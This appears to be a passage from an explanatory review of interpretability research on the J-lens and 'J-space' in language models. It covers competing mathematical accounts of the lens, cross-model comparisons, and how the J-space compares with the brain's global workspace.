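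This explains several of the findings without assuming a workspace. The formula gives the effect of a step of fixed length, so a direction's product doesn't depend on how far the activations usually move along it. A direction along which they barely vary can still have a large product. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the selected directions can explain any share of the variance. The J-space's small share is thus compatible with how the lens selects directions and is not evidence of a bottleneck.

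The bias toward steady effects could also help explain why the lens shows topics that persist over many tokens. Information with brief or context-dependent effects should mostly disappear from the average, which may be one reason the character count in the line-breaking task doesn't appear in the lens during ordinary writing.

Ostrow and colleagues tested their account on small transformers that predict tokens generated by a few hidden states moving around rings. They controlled how long each state persisted and how fast it moved, and these settings predicted how strongly the J-lens responded to it. The J-lens therefore responds more strongly to slow, persistent information even in a model whose task doesn't involve words or reasoning.

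However, the formula doesn't explain the swap experiments. The same swap to "China" produced "Yuan" in one prompt and "Beijing" in another. Averaging removes effects that differ from prompt to prompt like this. Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't rule out a workspace.

### Is the lens a best linear prediction?

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a different mathematical account. Let h be an activation and y the average of the final vectors at its own position and later ones. If the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

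average Jacobian = Cov(y, h)·Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov denotes covariance. The right-hand side is the matrix of the best linear prediction of y from h, in the sense of least squares. With one dimension and y = ReLU(h), for example, the slope is 1 when h is positive and 0 when it is negative. If h has a standard Gaussian distribution, the average slope is ½, and so is the slope of the best-fitting line.

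Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, because a few coordinates take extreme values. For example, suppose h is close to −1 on nine inputs out of ten and close to 9 on the tenth. The average slope of ReLU is then 0.1, because the unit is on for only a tenth of the inputs. But the best-fitting line passes near (−1, 0) and (9, 9), so its slope is about 0.9.

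Yan and colleagues derive a formula for this gap, so the disagreement is about how large it is in practice. They report that in Qwen3-8B, the error from non-Gaussian activations and the error from curvature both shrink in layers closer to the output. The lens could therefore fail in early layers regardless of what they contain, which weakens the case for a workspace that begins a third of the way through the model.

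They also found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. Some of these pairs connect a position with itself or a close neighbor. Others involve a few positions that affect many later ones or are affected by many earlier ones. Building the lens from only the strongest 10% to 20% of positions made it better at finding known intermediate concepts. A J-lens vector may therefore describe what the model is ready to output soon, or at a few important positions, more than what it might output at any later time.

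### J-lens vectors in other models

Most of the evidence about the J-space comes from Anthropic's own models, so results from elsewhere are valuable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, as described in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of invited responses by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026).

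*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compares J-lens vectors across 45 open-weight models to test whether words with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, language models from different families scored 0.50 in the first layer and 0.78 in late layers. The unembedding vectors alone scored 0.64. The extra agreement in late layers must come from the layers between them and the output, so J-lens vectors don't simply copy the geometry of the unembedding vectors.

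This doesn't make the J-space special within a model. Ordinary activations agreed across models about as well, with a score of 0.76. Murphy and Brostow also rotated a word's J-lens vector from a language model into an image classifier that had not been trained on text. The vector usually raised the score of the right kind of object above almost all others. An image classifier has little obvious need for a workspace that supports flexible reasoning, so an orderly set of J-lens vectors that transfers between models is weak evidence that either model has one.

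### How it differs from the brain's workspace

Stanislas Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, welcomed the J-space as a close analog of the brain's workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they also list differences, several of which concern the J-space's structure.

When a person becomes conscious of a stimulus, brain activity suddenly grows and spreads to many regions about a quarter of a second after the stimulus appears. This is called ignition. A stimulus just too weak to cause ignition produces only a brief, local response. At the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes triggers the full response and sometimes doesn't. Dehaene and Naccache asked for evidence of a similar all-or-none step in the model, and Anthropic added the mixed-embedding test after their first draft.

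That test covers only part of what they asked for. It shows that the model selects one of two countries, but the input always contains a full-strength mixture of both. They had suggested varying the strength of a single stimulus, such as the contrast of an image, to see whether it enters the J-space suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually. That pattern would be stronger evidence of a threshold for entry.

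Human working memory also has a smaller capacity, usually three or four items rather than 25. But Dehaene and Naccache point out that several J-lens vectors can describe one object or scene, and suggest treating the contents as a single state of mind. The list experiments support this.

They also expect the brain's workspace to depend on particular neurons, which have long connections and are most common in regions such as the prefrontal cortex. The J-space has no units of its own, so nobody can isolate it by finding its neurons. They think this difference matters little for whether a machine can have a workspace.

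A forward pass lacks the loops that keep information active in the brain's workspace. Dehaene and Naccache see the succession of layers and the tokens the model writes as partial substitutes, but neither keeps a representation active in one place. A concept can remain in the J-space over many tokens, but the model has to copy or recompute it at each position.

### A distinct workspace or a shared code?

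The model may have a distinct workspace, which the J-lens captures imperfectly. Information outside this workspace would then have to enter it before the model could use that information flexibly. Alternatively, the stream may contain one large population of features that differ in how many components read them. Features that stand for words would be among the most widely read because a language model ultimately outputs words. In that case, the J-space would be a shared code within a distributed stream, and researchers would choose where to draw its boundary.

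Both interpretations predict that many components read J-lens vectors, that swapping one country for another can change the answers to several questions at once, and that most of the variance lies outside the J-space. They differ about the boundary. A distinct workspace should have a fairly clear one, with widely read directions inside and narrowly read ones outside. In the experiment with six groups of features, the number of units that preferred each group fell steadily from one group to the next, which favors a shared code. This isn't conclusive. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues note that autoencoder features may mix representations from inside and outside the J-space, which could blur a real boundary.

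The intervention results suggest that the workspace is distinct from the rest of the stream. With the J-space contents held fixed, swapping the rest of a concept's representation rarely changed the answer to a two-hop question. We would expect a larger effect if many different kinds of direction could supply the same information directly, unless the fixed contents overrode the swap. The competition between a calculation and a concept also supports a distinct workspace, but that evidence comes from a single kind of task.

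The evidence for a difference in use is currently stronger than the evidence for a structural boundary. A finding from the MLP blocks suggests a way to test both interpretations further. Early in the band, the blocks responded even more strongly to the most J-space-aligned autoencoder features than to the J-lens vectors themselves. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues think these features may lie closer to the true workspace, since J-lens vectors can represent only single tokens. Researchers could look for other widely read directions, including ones that don't correspond to any word, and swap them in the same way. If those swaps also changed many answers correctly, either the workspace would extend beyond what the model can easily put into words, or widely read directions would be common in the stream. If the swaps failed even though the directions were just as widely read, the verbal directions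 would have a role that being widely read can't explain on its own.

It would help even more to know how information enters the J-space. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues haven't identified the mechanism that, for example, brings in the character count only when a question requires it. If a small set of components controls entry, then after disabling them the model should no longer be able to say how long the line is, but the count should remain intact outside the J-space and the line breaks should still be correct. If no such set exists, and each task uses the count through its own circuits, it would be harder to justify calling the J-space a separate part of the stream.
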